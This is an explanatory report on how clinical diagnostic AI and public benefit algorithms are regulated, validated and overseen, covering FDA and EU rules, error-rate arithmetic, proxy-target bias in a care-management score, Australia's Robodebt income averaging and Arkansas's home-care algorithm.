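# Governing AI in clinical diagnosis and public benefit decisions: validation, monitoring and human oversight

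## Where AI enters diagnosis and public decisions, and how its errors are counted

Hospitals and public agencies use software to help decide whether a scan shows a tumour, whether a patient is about to become dangerously ill, how much home care the state will pay for, and which benefit claims to investigate. Much of this software is called artificial intelligence (AI). Governing it means deciding what a hospital or agency must know about a system before relying on it, how to detect a decline in its performance, and which part of the decision a person must make. The rules for medicine are older because the law treats much diagnostic software as a medical device. Benefit agencies work mostly under general administrative, equality and data protection law.

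In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices and keeps a list of those that use AI. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counted 1,614 devices on the list in September 2026. Of these, 1,230 are in radiology, and none uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Hospitals also use AI that is not on the list, because Congress excluded administrative software, electronic patient records and some programs that advise clinicians from the legal definition of a device (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). In public benefits, the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) counted only one machine-learning model in live use at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), with four more in development and testing.

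### Five kinds of system

Image-reading software estimates whether a scan or photograph shows disease. The Berlin company Vara sells one such product for mammograms. In its usual mode, it marks suspicious regions and grades how suspicious each one is while a radiologist reads the same images. Tools from the early 2000s only marked regions and, according to Vara, marked far too many harmless ones.

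Other systems run inside the patient record and produce a risk score, which ranks people by their estimated chance of an outcome. The best-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the records company Epic Systems. Sepsis is organ failure caused by infection, and it kills quickly. The model gives every emergency and admitted patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists its inputs, which include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs and medication. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites Epic figures that put the current version in 731 hospitals by August 2025.

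A third kind uses an assessment to set a person's entitlement. In Australia, an assessor visits an older person at home and enters answers about mobility, memory and daily living into the Integrated Assessment Tool. The tool scores the answers and assigns the person to one of eight funding classes.

Agencies also score claims to choose which ones staff will check. The DWP's only live model does this for advances, which are early payments to people who cannot get by until their first instalment of Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit. The DWP's official record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the output as the probability that a request is fraudulent. The department withholds the number of cases. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, puts it at around one million people in a year.

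Finally, some tools rank people for a service that cannot reach everyone. Many American cities and counties have ranked homeless people for supportive housing with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which adds up points for factors such as chronic illness and time spent on the street. A higher score for one person moves others down the list, so an error in one person's score can also harm someone else.

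### Learned models and written rules

Some of these systems are learned models, whose rules come from training rather than being written in advance. The developer gathers past cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit those outcomes. The first Epic sepsis model was a weighted sum of inputs with fixed weights. The second combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. At all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, it had further training on local patients before going live. The DWP's model learned from the outcomes of earlier advance requests, and so partly from caseworkers' decisions about them.

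Other systems, such as the Australian tool and the DWP's data-matching systems, apply rules that people wrote. The DWP's systems highlight discrepancies between the department's records and those of other agencies, and the barristers' magazine Counsel contrasts them with the learned model.

Australia's health department relies on this distinction when it insists that its tool is not AI. The policy scholar Davy argues in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that the label is less important than whether people can see how the system works, whether professionals can use their judgement, and whether anyone is accountable for the result. She is surely right from the point of view of an older person who receives less care than last year, but the distinction still matters for testing. A reader can check a written rule against the law if the agency publishes it, though Australia has not released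 the classification logic. A learned model has no written rule to check, so the main way to find out how well it works is to run it on cases and count the errors.

### Who acts, and who decides

The developer builds or supplies the system, and the deployer is the hospital or agency that uses it on patients or claimants. A regulator may oversee either. A professional or caseworker receives the output, and the person affected often doesn't know that a system was involved. One organisation can hold more than one of these roles. The DWP built its advances model itself and reports no third-party involvement, so the body that vouches for the model also gains from using it. Epic supplies its sepsis model to hospitals, but local training makes each hospital partly a developer of the version it runs.

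An AI system may inform a decision or make it. In September 2026 Vara won European certification for a mode in which its software makes the decision, reporting clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Every other scan still goes to at least one radiologist. The FDA had authorised IDx-DR in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM, the German study of 463,094 women that Vara presents as the foundation for the certificate, tested software assisting radiologists rather than replacing them.

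The boundary is harder to draw in benefits work. The DWP says its model makes no automated decisions, which is true of refusals. A caseworker reviews each flagged request and approves or declines it, without seeing the score or knowing that a model flagged the case. But the same official record mentions requests that the department approves automatically, so the model does help determine who gets paid without human review. With the Australian tool, a trained assessor is present for the whole interview, but the rules let the assessor change the classification only in a few predefined circumstances.

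### One thousand people

Suppose a hospital runs a system on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The arithmetic is the same for 1,000 benefit claims, 100 of which are incorrect.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System raises a flag | 80 true positives | 90 false alarms | 170 |
| System raises no flag | 20 misses | 810 true negatives | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

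Prevalence is the share of people who have the condition, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of those people whom the system flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of unaffected people whom it does not flag: 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition: 80 of 170, or 47%.

So most of this system's flags are wrong, even though both of its percentages look respectable. Overall accuracy does not help much either, because the system classifies 890 people correctly, while one that never flagged anybody would classify 900 correctly.

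Positive predictive value depends on prevalence as well as on the software:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the numbers above, the share of flags that are right is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. The share would be much lower if the same system were used in breast screening, where PRAIM's two groups had about six detected cancers per 1,000 women. Among 10,000 women, including 60 with cancer, it would flag 48 of those with cancer and 994 healthy women, so fewer than 5% of its flags would be right.

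The same effect occurs in real hospitals. Wong and colleagues evaluated the second Epic model across 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, specificity was 96% at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 88% at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet 26% of the flagged encounters in Oregon were true cases, compared with 20% in Cleveland, because sepsis was more common in Oregon (6.4% of encounters, compared with 1.8%).

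Those percentages count each hospital visit as one case, but staff respond to individual alerts. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, staff at the four sites would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. On Epic's advice, the study also excluded people who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. Counting them as misses would lower the 60% sensitivity to about 42%.

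Benefit agencies also have difficulty establishing which requests are fraudulent. The DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports a "true discovery rate", which is the same measure as positive predictive value. It counts a flag as correct when a caseworker refuses the payment, so the rate includes any mistakes caseworkers make. Missed fraud is even harder to measure, since nobody normally investigates a request that raised no flag. The DWP therefore also sends caseworkers a random sample of low-risk requests. It reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective at finding fraud than a random control sample. This figure is useful, but the positive predictive value also depends on the fraud rate in the control sample. It would be about 3% if that rate were 1%, and 29% if it were 10%.

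### Moving the threshold

Most of these systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system raises a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold in the table's example lifts sensitivity to 90% and cuts specificity to 75%. The system then finds 90 cases and misses 10, but false alarms rise from 90 to 225 and only 29% of flags are correct. A higher threshold might give 60% sensitivity and 97% specificity, in which case the system would find 60 cases, miss 40 and raise 27 false alarms, and 69% of flags would be correct.

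The software is identical in all three versions, but the number of false alarms for each additional case found depends on the threshold. Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 20 more cases, with about three more false alarms for each. Lowering it from middle to low finds ten more cases and adds 135 false alarms, or about 14 for each. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed case, whether or not they thought of it that way.

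Researchers often avoid this choice by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The sepsis model scored between 0.82 and 0.92 across the four health systems. That is decent ranking, but a ward cannot use the AUROC alone to predict how many alerts to expect or to set a threshold. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

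### What a false alarm costs

On a ward, a false sepsis alarm takes up a nurse's time and may lead to blood tests or antibiotics the patient did not need. A missed case can be fatal, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. The patients affected by false alarms are also patients the system might save, and fourteen false alarms for one more patient treated in time may be a fair trade as long as staff keep reading the alerts.

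In a benefits office, a missed fraud loses public money, while a false alarm harms the claimant, who gains nothing from the check. How serious that harm is depends on what the agency does next. An honest person whom the DWP model flags waits a median of one extra day for the advance, which is unpleasant for someone short of food money but temporary. Michigan, by contrast, used its MiDAS system to accuse over 40,000 people of unemployment fraud with no human involvement, and demanded repayment with 400% penalties. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, reports that an audit found 93% of the accusations wrong and that more than a thousand people declared bankruptcy.

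The gain from a correct flag can be modest. The DWP's top official told MPs that the advances model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff rejected (Civil Service World, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). That is no more than about £700 a request, which might justify delaying some honest claimants by a day but plainly doesn't justify accusing them of fraud. An agency that treats a flag as a finding of fraud needs a far higher threshold or a different process.

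Lawmakers, regulators and auditors make three main demands of AI systems used in diagnosis and public benefit decisions. They want evidence, before a system influences any decision, that it works on the people whose cases it will score. They also expect the developer or deployer to keep monitoring its performance, because patients, claimants and records change. Finally, they want a person to keep a real part in the decision, with the authority and information to override the system's output. How strictly each demand applies depends on the system's legal class.

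## Which systems the rules cover and how strictly

A system's legal class depends first on its intended use, meaning the purpose, users and population the developer states for it. The American definition of a medical device, quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, covers anything "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions" or meant to treat or prevent disease. A developer can therefore move software in or out of regulation by changing its stated use, even if the code stays the same. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the example of a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against this program, but it does intend to enforce them if the developer offers the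 same program to predict heart trouble in the next 24 hours.

Once the rules apply, the risk class determines how much the developer has to prove.

### The American exemption for advice to clinicians

Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from the device definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not process a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern from a sensor such as a heart monitor.
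2. It displays or analyses medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients does not qualify.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody intends the professional to rely primarily on it.

The first criterion keeps every product that reads images under the rules, which helps explain why radiology dominates the FDA's list. It also brings in software that uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor, but not software that uses a single laboratory glucose result.

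The FDA relaxed its position on the third criterion in January 2026. Software still fails the criterion if it issues one specific diagnosis or treatment. But if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now exercises "enforcement discretion": the software is still legally a device, but the FDA does not enforce the device requirements. This is less secure than an exemption, since the FDA can withdraw it by publishing a new document. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January. In between, as JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports, it withdrew its separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, and the 29 January version still refers developers to the withdrawn document.

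The fourth criterion is the most disputed. The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet it, because the clinician has no time to review anything. The agency also expects time pressure to worsen automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. On that reading, a sepsis score meant to prompt treatment within hours is a device. MedTech Dive reports that the 2022 version of the guidance had already brought sepsis and stroke scores under the agency's oversight. Guidance is not binding, so its effect depends largely on whether the FDA acts on it.

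Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, argued in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025) that the 2022 version went too far. He said suppliers of patient-record software would leave out useful analysis to avoid having the whole record count as a device. He would exempt tools that add to a clinician's information without making the decision, provided they met FDA criteria for design and validation, and check their effects once hospitals were using them. Critics including the chairman of the Senate health committee also complained that the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). They are right that the statute does not mention urgency, but it does require that the clinician be able to review the basis for the advice, and a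 nurse with a deteriorating patient and a few minutes to act can't usefully do that.

### Clearance, De Novo and approval

TechTarget lists three routes to the American market: premarket clearance, De Novo classification and premarket approval. Most AI products go through premarket clearance, also known as 510(k). The developer must show that the new product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already lawfully on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise a new kind of safety question, and the developer's data must show that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate.

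Clearance is therefore a comparison with an older device, and it can be no stronger than the evidence behind that device. It does not show that patients do better or that a product will work in a particular hospital. Stanford Medicine (2025) quotes a report from a summit held by the medical journal JAMA, which found that clearance "does not necessarily require demonstration of improved clinical outcomes". *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* notes that clearances often rest on past records that come from a single institution, belong to the developer and are unpublished. A hospital considering such a product cannot tell whether the test patients resembled its own.

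A developer with no predicate can apply for De Novo classification if the product's risk is low or moderate. The FDA then judges the product on its own evidence and writes special controls, which are conditions that later products of the same type must meet. IDx-DR, the system for diabetic eye disease, took this route in 2018. A competitor, EyeArt, received 510(k) clearance in 2020 by comparison with IDx-DR, but still needed its own clinical study because the special controls required one. A buyer can therefore learn rather little about the depth of the evidence from the label "510(k)", and a hospital should read the FDA's summary of the individual decision.

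Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices. The developer must provide evidence about the product itself, usually including clinical trials, that gives reasonable assurance it is safe and effective.

All three routes work best for a product with one stated purpose. Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) describes the FDA's frameworks as built for static devices with specific indications, and a chatbot that answers any medical question is neither static nor limited to specific indications. Dreyer and Hillis (2026), who practise at Massachusetts General Hospital, complain in *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* that the agency defended its current system against a petition arguing that the system did not suit newer AI.

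### Europe's two layers

The European Union regulates most medical AI under two laws at once. The older is the Medical Device Regulation, whose Rule 11 classifies software by the harm that could result from the decisions it informs. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, unless those decisions could lead to a serious deterioration in health or to surgery (class IIb), or to death or irreversible deterioration (class III). Software that monitors vital signs is also in class IIb if a change in them could put the patient in immediate danger. Most remaining software is in class I. An independent certifier, called a notified body, must examine products in class IIa or above before sale, but developers can certify most class I software themselves.

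The AI Act, the newer law, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Their developers must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation, and meet standards of accuracy, oversight and monitoring. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects this to include the vast majority of AI devices, except some in class I. Industry associations wanted device law alone to govern these devices, and the European Parliament proposed a version of that, but the final text applies both laws. As a concession, the European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it will reduce where device law already gives equal protection. The Commission has also proposed revising device law in a way that would leave the AI Act with only a limited role for medical products.

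Systems can also be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use. The list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes systems that triage emergency patients or set priorities for dispatching ambulances. If a triage tool is also a medical device, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires its developer to follow the device procedure.

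Article 6(3) exempts listed systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk of harm. A developer can claim the exemption for a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. But a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their health, finances, reliability or behaviour. Most learned models in benefits work do this. A developer who claims the exemption must write down the reasoning and register the system in a public EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, but the law firm Cooley reports that Parliament and the member states refused.

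None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their developers significantly change the design. Cooley's overview gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for systems that public authorities use. That date comes from the article on existing systems, so it applies only to systems already on the market when the duties begin. A benefit agency with an old system could still have nearly four more years to comply.

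### What public agencies owe in the United States and Canada

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies and replaced a Biden administration memo. It defines "high-impact AI" as AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, including decisions about access to government programmes and services. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. It must then monitor the system's performance, train its operators, maintain human oversight, give people a way to appeal, and consider feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these minimum practices or stop using the system, although a senior AI official in each agency can grant waivers.

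The memo does not bind the states, which run unemployment insurance and most of Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. It would therefore not have stopped Michigan's MiDAS. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, has published a guide to using AI in Medicaid eligibility decisions, with input from more than 40 health organisations (Hooper Lundy summarises it). States do not have to follow the guide.

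Canada grades its federal systems more finely. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department answers a questionnaire about the decision, the people affected, the data and how reversible the effects are. The answers produce a score, which the department may reduce by 15% if it has taken enough precautions. The final score places the system on one of four levels.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Expected effect of the decision | Who may make it |
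|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system alone |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; permanent | A person makes the final decision |

Other duties increase with the level. Outside experts must review systems at level II and above, and level IV systems also need approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration. The weakness is that the department scores its own system, although it must publish its answers, so outsiders can at least dispute them.

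### A formula, a home-made model and a list of files

The definition of AI can determine whether rules cover a tool like the Australian one that puts older people into eight funding classes. The EU's AI Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. OMB's memo has a similar exclusion. Under either, a ministry could use a hand-written formula to set thousands of people's care budgets without meeting any extra requirements. Canada's directive includes rule-based systems in its definition, and a federal department using such a tool would probably reach level III, because a low classification affects a frail person for months or years.

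The tool is a formula if officials chose its points and cut-offs by hand, but it starts to resemble a learned model with frozen weights if statisticians fitted them to records of past care. Outsiders cannot tell which description fits while the classification logic remains secret, and the agency that controls this evidence wants to avoid having the tool labelled a learned model.

A hospital that builds its own prediction model raises a different difficulty, because the FDA's routes assume a company bringing a product to market and the hospital isn't selling anything. *From code to care in hours* describes individual clinicians building working prototypes in hours or days, and warns of health systems filling up with unvalidated tools. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* notes that researchers and AI companies can face more scrutiny than suppliers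 of patient record systems, even when they all deploy models with equivalent functions.

In 2026 Gottlieb proposed that Congress write a separate law for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. The law would regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. Three experts told RAPS that they support the plan (*Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*).

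Others would base the rules on the model's risk instead of the type of hospital. Weissman and colleagues, whose work is described in Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, use CLIA, the federal rules for medical laboratories, as their template. CLIA grades each test by its complexity and the harm a wrong result could do. Anyone can use a pregnancy test at home, while a cancer test needs verification and monitoring in every laboratory that runs it, under a named director who is responsible for the results.

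The choice between these plans depends partly on how far hospitals can be trusted to check their own work. Robert Califf, another former head of the FDA, told the JAMA summit that no American health system can currently validate an AI algorithm once it is in use. If Califf is right, Gottlieb's plan would have to create the capacity it relies on. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), an article on voluntary standards for hospitals, is more hopeful about big academic centres. But a law limited to those centres would not cover the community hospital with one enterprising clinician, where an unchecked model is probably a greater risk. The laboratory approach would cover that hospital too, so it seems the better starting point.

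Under existing EU rules, a hospital may make and use its own medical device without assessment by a notified body if it runs a quality system, documents the device, does not pass it to another organisation, and can explain why no product on the market meets its patients' needs. Since a device becomes high-risk under the AI Act only if it needs outside assessment, an in-house model may also avoid that status, unless its use is listed in Annex III.

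The third hard case is a score that only selects files for review, like the DWP's model for benefit advances. None of the regimes described here binds the DWP, but an agency in an EU country that ran the same model could not rely on the exemption for preparatory tasks, because estimating the chance that a particular person is committing fraud is profiling. A stronger argument for the agency is that choosing which files to check is not evaluating eligibility, so the model is not on the Annex III list. The limit on profiling does not defeat this argument, because it applies only to listed systems.

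The argument is a reasonable reading of the text, but it describes the practice badly. A flag delays the payment, and the department approves some requests automatically, so the score affects who gets money and when. The same dispute could arise under OMB's memo, where an agency might call the caseworker's review the principal basis for the decision and the score only a prompt. Canada's directive avoids most of this dispute because it also covers assessments that contribute to a decision.

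### Consequence or technology

These cases support regulating a system according to how its errors affect people, rather than whether it counts as AI. A rule tied to technology gives agencies an incentive to describe their systems in whichever way attracts fewer duties.

The FDA already uses a test of this kind for AI in drug trials. It considers how heavily a decision depends on the model and how much harm a wrong output could cause, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA’s evolving regulatory framework for AI use in drug, device clinical trials*. The test also gives sensible results for benefits systems. MiDAS scores high on both counts, since it accused people without human involvement and the penalties ruined some of them. The Australian tool also scores high, because assessors can rarely change its result. The DWP's model has some influence over each flagged request, but a wrong flag usually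 causes a day's delay, so it would face lighter duties than either.

One objection is that such a rule would cover almost everything. Governments rely on eligibility forms, points tables and spreadsheets, and most of them affect somebody's money. If each needed the evidence that a medical device needs, agencies would either spend heavily on paperwork or go back to unwritten judgement, which nobody can test. In medicine, Bipartisan Policy Center (2026) reports that some manufacturers have discontinued promising tools, citing the cost and complexity of the FDA process. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that the agency's growing requirements favour large suppliers and will concentrate the market. Under the voluntary standards, hospitals would also need executives with AI expertise, a committee, and continuous monitoring of accuracy and errors across patient groups.

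Some of that cost comes from how regulators work, not how much evidence they want. In *Written Testimony* to Congress, Obermeyer (2025) called the FDA's reviews lengthy and opaque, and proposed that the FDA focus on measuring how well a system predicts outcomes in representative data that was not used to develop it. For a learned model, this would be cheaper and more informative than much of the evidence now submitted. It would do little for a funding formula that sets how many hours of care a person gets, because there is no future outcome to score the formula against. The benefits agency has to check such a formula against the law and find out how it affects real claimants.

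How much checking a system needs should depend on the harm it could cause. Its technology should affect only the kind of checking, a narrower role than most of these laws give it. Canada's questionnaire comes closest to this approach. Its lowest level also addresses much of the objection that the rules are too broad, since a department can place a harmless spreadsheet there and face very few requirements.

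## Whether the output measures what the clinic or the law asks

A system's target is the quantity or category that its developer built it to predict or compute. Target validity is the extent to which that target matches what the clinical or legal decision depends on. The match is often imperfect because nobody has recorded what the decision depends on, so the developer picks a proxy target, something easier to measure that tends to rise and fall with it. For example, medical bills can be a proxy for how ill a patient is.

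Accuracy is how closely the outputs agree with the target, whatever the target is. Sensitivity, specificity and the AUROC don't measure whether the target is the right one, so a system can do well on all three and still send help to the wrong people. Software that looks for tumours and misses half of them has a valid target but poor accuracy. Lawfulness depends on whether the organisation has the legal power to decide in this way. A benefits formula might have a valid target and perfect arithmetic and still be unlawful because the agency skipped a legally required public consultation.

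No statute defines which patients most need a nurse's attention, so a hospital can choose among several defensible targets. Benefits law is stricter and often specifies what counts as income, whose income counts and over what period. An agency that calculates something else makes both a measurement error and a legal error, and calculating the wrong quantity more accurately won't fix either one.

### Medical bills and medical need

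American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra nursing attention and easier access to appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use risk scores to help decide who gets them. By industry estimates, these tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

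The score was meant to find patients with complex health needs, but the model behind it predicted total medical spending in the coming year. It did so from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Its predictions were accurate for both Black and white patients, so anyone validating it against spending would have passed it. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059.

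The researchers also had the patients' medical records, so they could compare illness as well as cost. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The study suggests several possible causes, including difficulty in getting to appointments, mistrust of doctors and discrimination by them, but does not separate their effects. The difference in spending was real, and the model underestimated Black patients' needs more as it learned to predict that difference more accurately.

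To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure depends on using the number of chronic conditions to measure need, which is itself a proxy, because the hospital wanted to know who would benefit most from the programme. Still, people who see doctors less often tend to receive fewer diagnoses, so the count may well understate the gap.

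The researchers then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

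Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost made the model about a quarter worse at finding expensive patients and nearly doubled the Black share of the group. A hospital that mainly wants to save money could defend predicting total cost, but it would then have to stop describing the score as a measure of need.

The developer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the developer planned to build better measures of health into a later version.

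Other researchers have since turned the finding into checks that a hospital can run. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has reviewers check whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method for comparing possible targets before anyone builds a full model. The method identified the least biased of three targets from a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) warns that adding inputs can improve the prediction of the proxy while worsening the prediction of what the hospital cares about. These methods all need an independent measure of need to compare with the proxy, and clinicians should choose that measure.

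### Annual income and fortnightly income

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar substitution with a written formula. By statute, Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services took people's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over fortnights and compared the result with what each person had reported at the time. If this suggested an overpayment, the person had to explain the difference, sometimes for a year as far back as 2010–11. The department raised a debt against anyone who did not explain it.

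In this invented example with simplified rules, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. The claimant works for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, earns A$2,000 in each and claims nothing. Then she loses her job. For the remaining 13 fortnights she earns nothing, reports this and receives the full A$600 each time.

Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. On that figure, her entitlement while out of work would have been:

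600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$150 a fortnight

The system therefore finds an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, and she receives a demand for A$5,850. She owes nothing, even though the tax office's figure for her annual income and the division are both correct.

Errors like this do not cancel out across claimants, because people mostly claim when they are earning less than usual. Averaging shifts earnings from their working months into their benefit months, which tends to create debts rather than hide them. Students are especially at risk because the academic year and the tax year do not line up, as the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford explains on Austaxpolicy. Averaging is reliable only for someone who earned about the same every fortnight. According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia decision that approved the first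 class-action settlement, a debt was invalid if officials relied solely on averaging and had no other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant fortnightly income.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2023 a public inquiry, the Robodebt Royal Commission, found that the scheme neither produced accurate results nor complied with the income rules in the Social Security Act (*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services had pointed out in late 2014 that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. Yet the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention income averaging, and said falsely that the way of assessing income would not change. An accurate one-sentence description of the calculation would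 have shown ministers that it conflicted with the law.

In June 2026, the court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of A$112 million from 2021. The new settlement includes A$475 million for compensation, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment. The court expects the last payments in July 2028. About 125,000 people have registered, and the total cost to the government is above A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The budget package that contained the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In September 2026, Parliament passed a bill to protect the compensation (OPAX's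 *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026)). According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the bill exempts the compensation from tax and benefit income tests.

### Home care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for home care for some disabled people through Medicaid. Until 2016, nurses assessed each person and used their judgement to set the weekly hours. The state then began using an algorithm that took the nurses' answers to a standard questionnaire and put each person into a group with a fixed number of weekly hours. Many people lost hours even though their condition had not improved.

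Some of them sued, and the federal case, Jacobs v. Gillespie, went to trial in October 2016. Calo and Citron's *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) cites the testimony of Brant Fries, who had helped develop the underlying classification. The litigation exposed errors of accuracy that a programmer could fix. The software did not properly account for diabetes and cerebral palsy, and it gave some people fewer hours than the state's own method would have allowed.

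The deeper problem, which correct code would not have fixed, was that the classification groups people by how much care similar people tend to use, whereas the state had to decide how many hours of care a particular person needed to live safely at home. The two can differ a great deal for someone with an unusual combination of disabilities, or with a relative who can no longer help. Under the old system, a nurse could have allowed for these circumstances.

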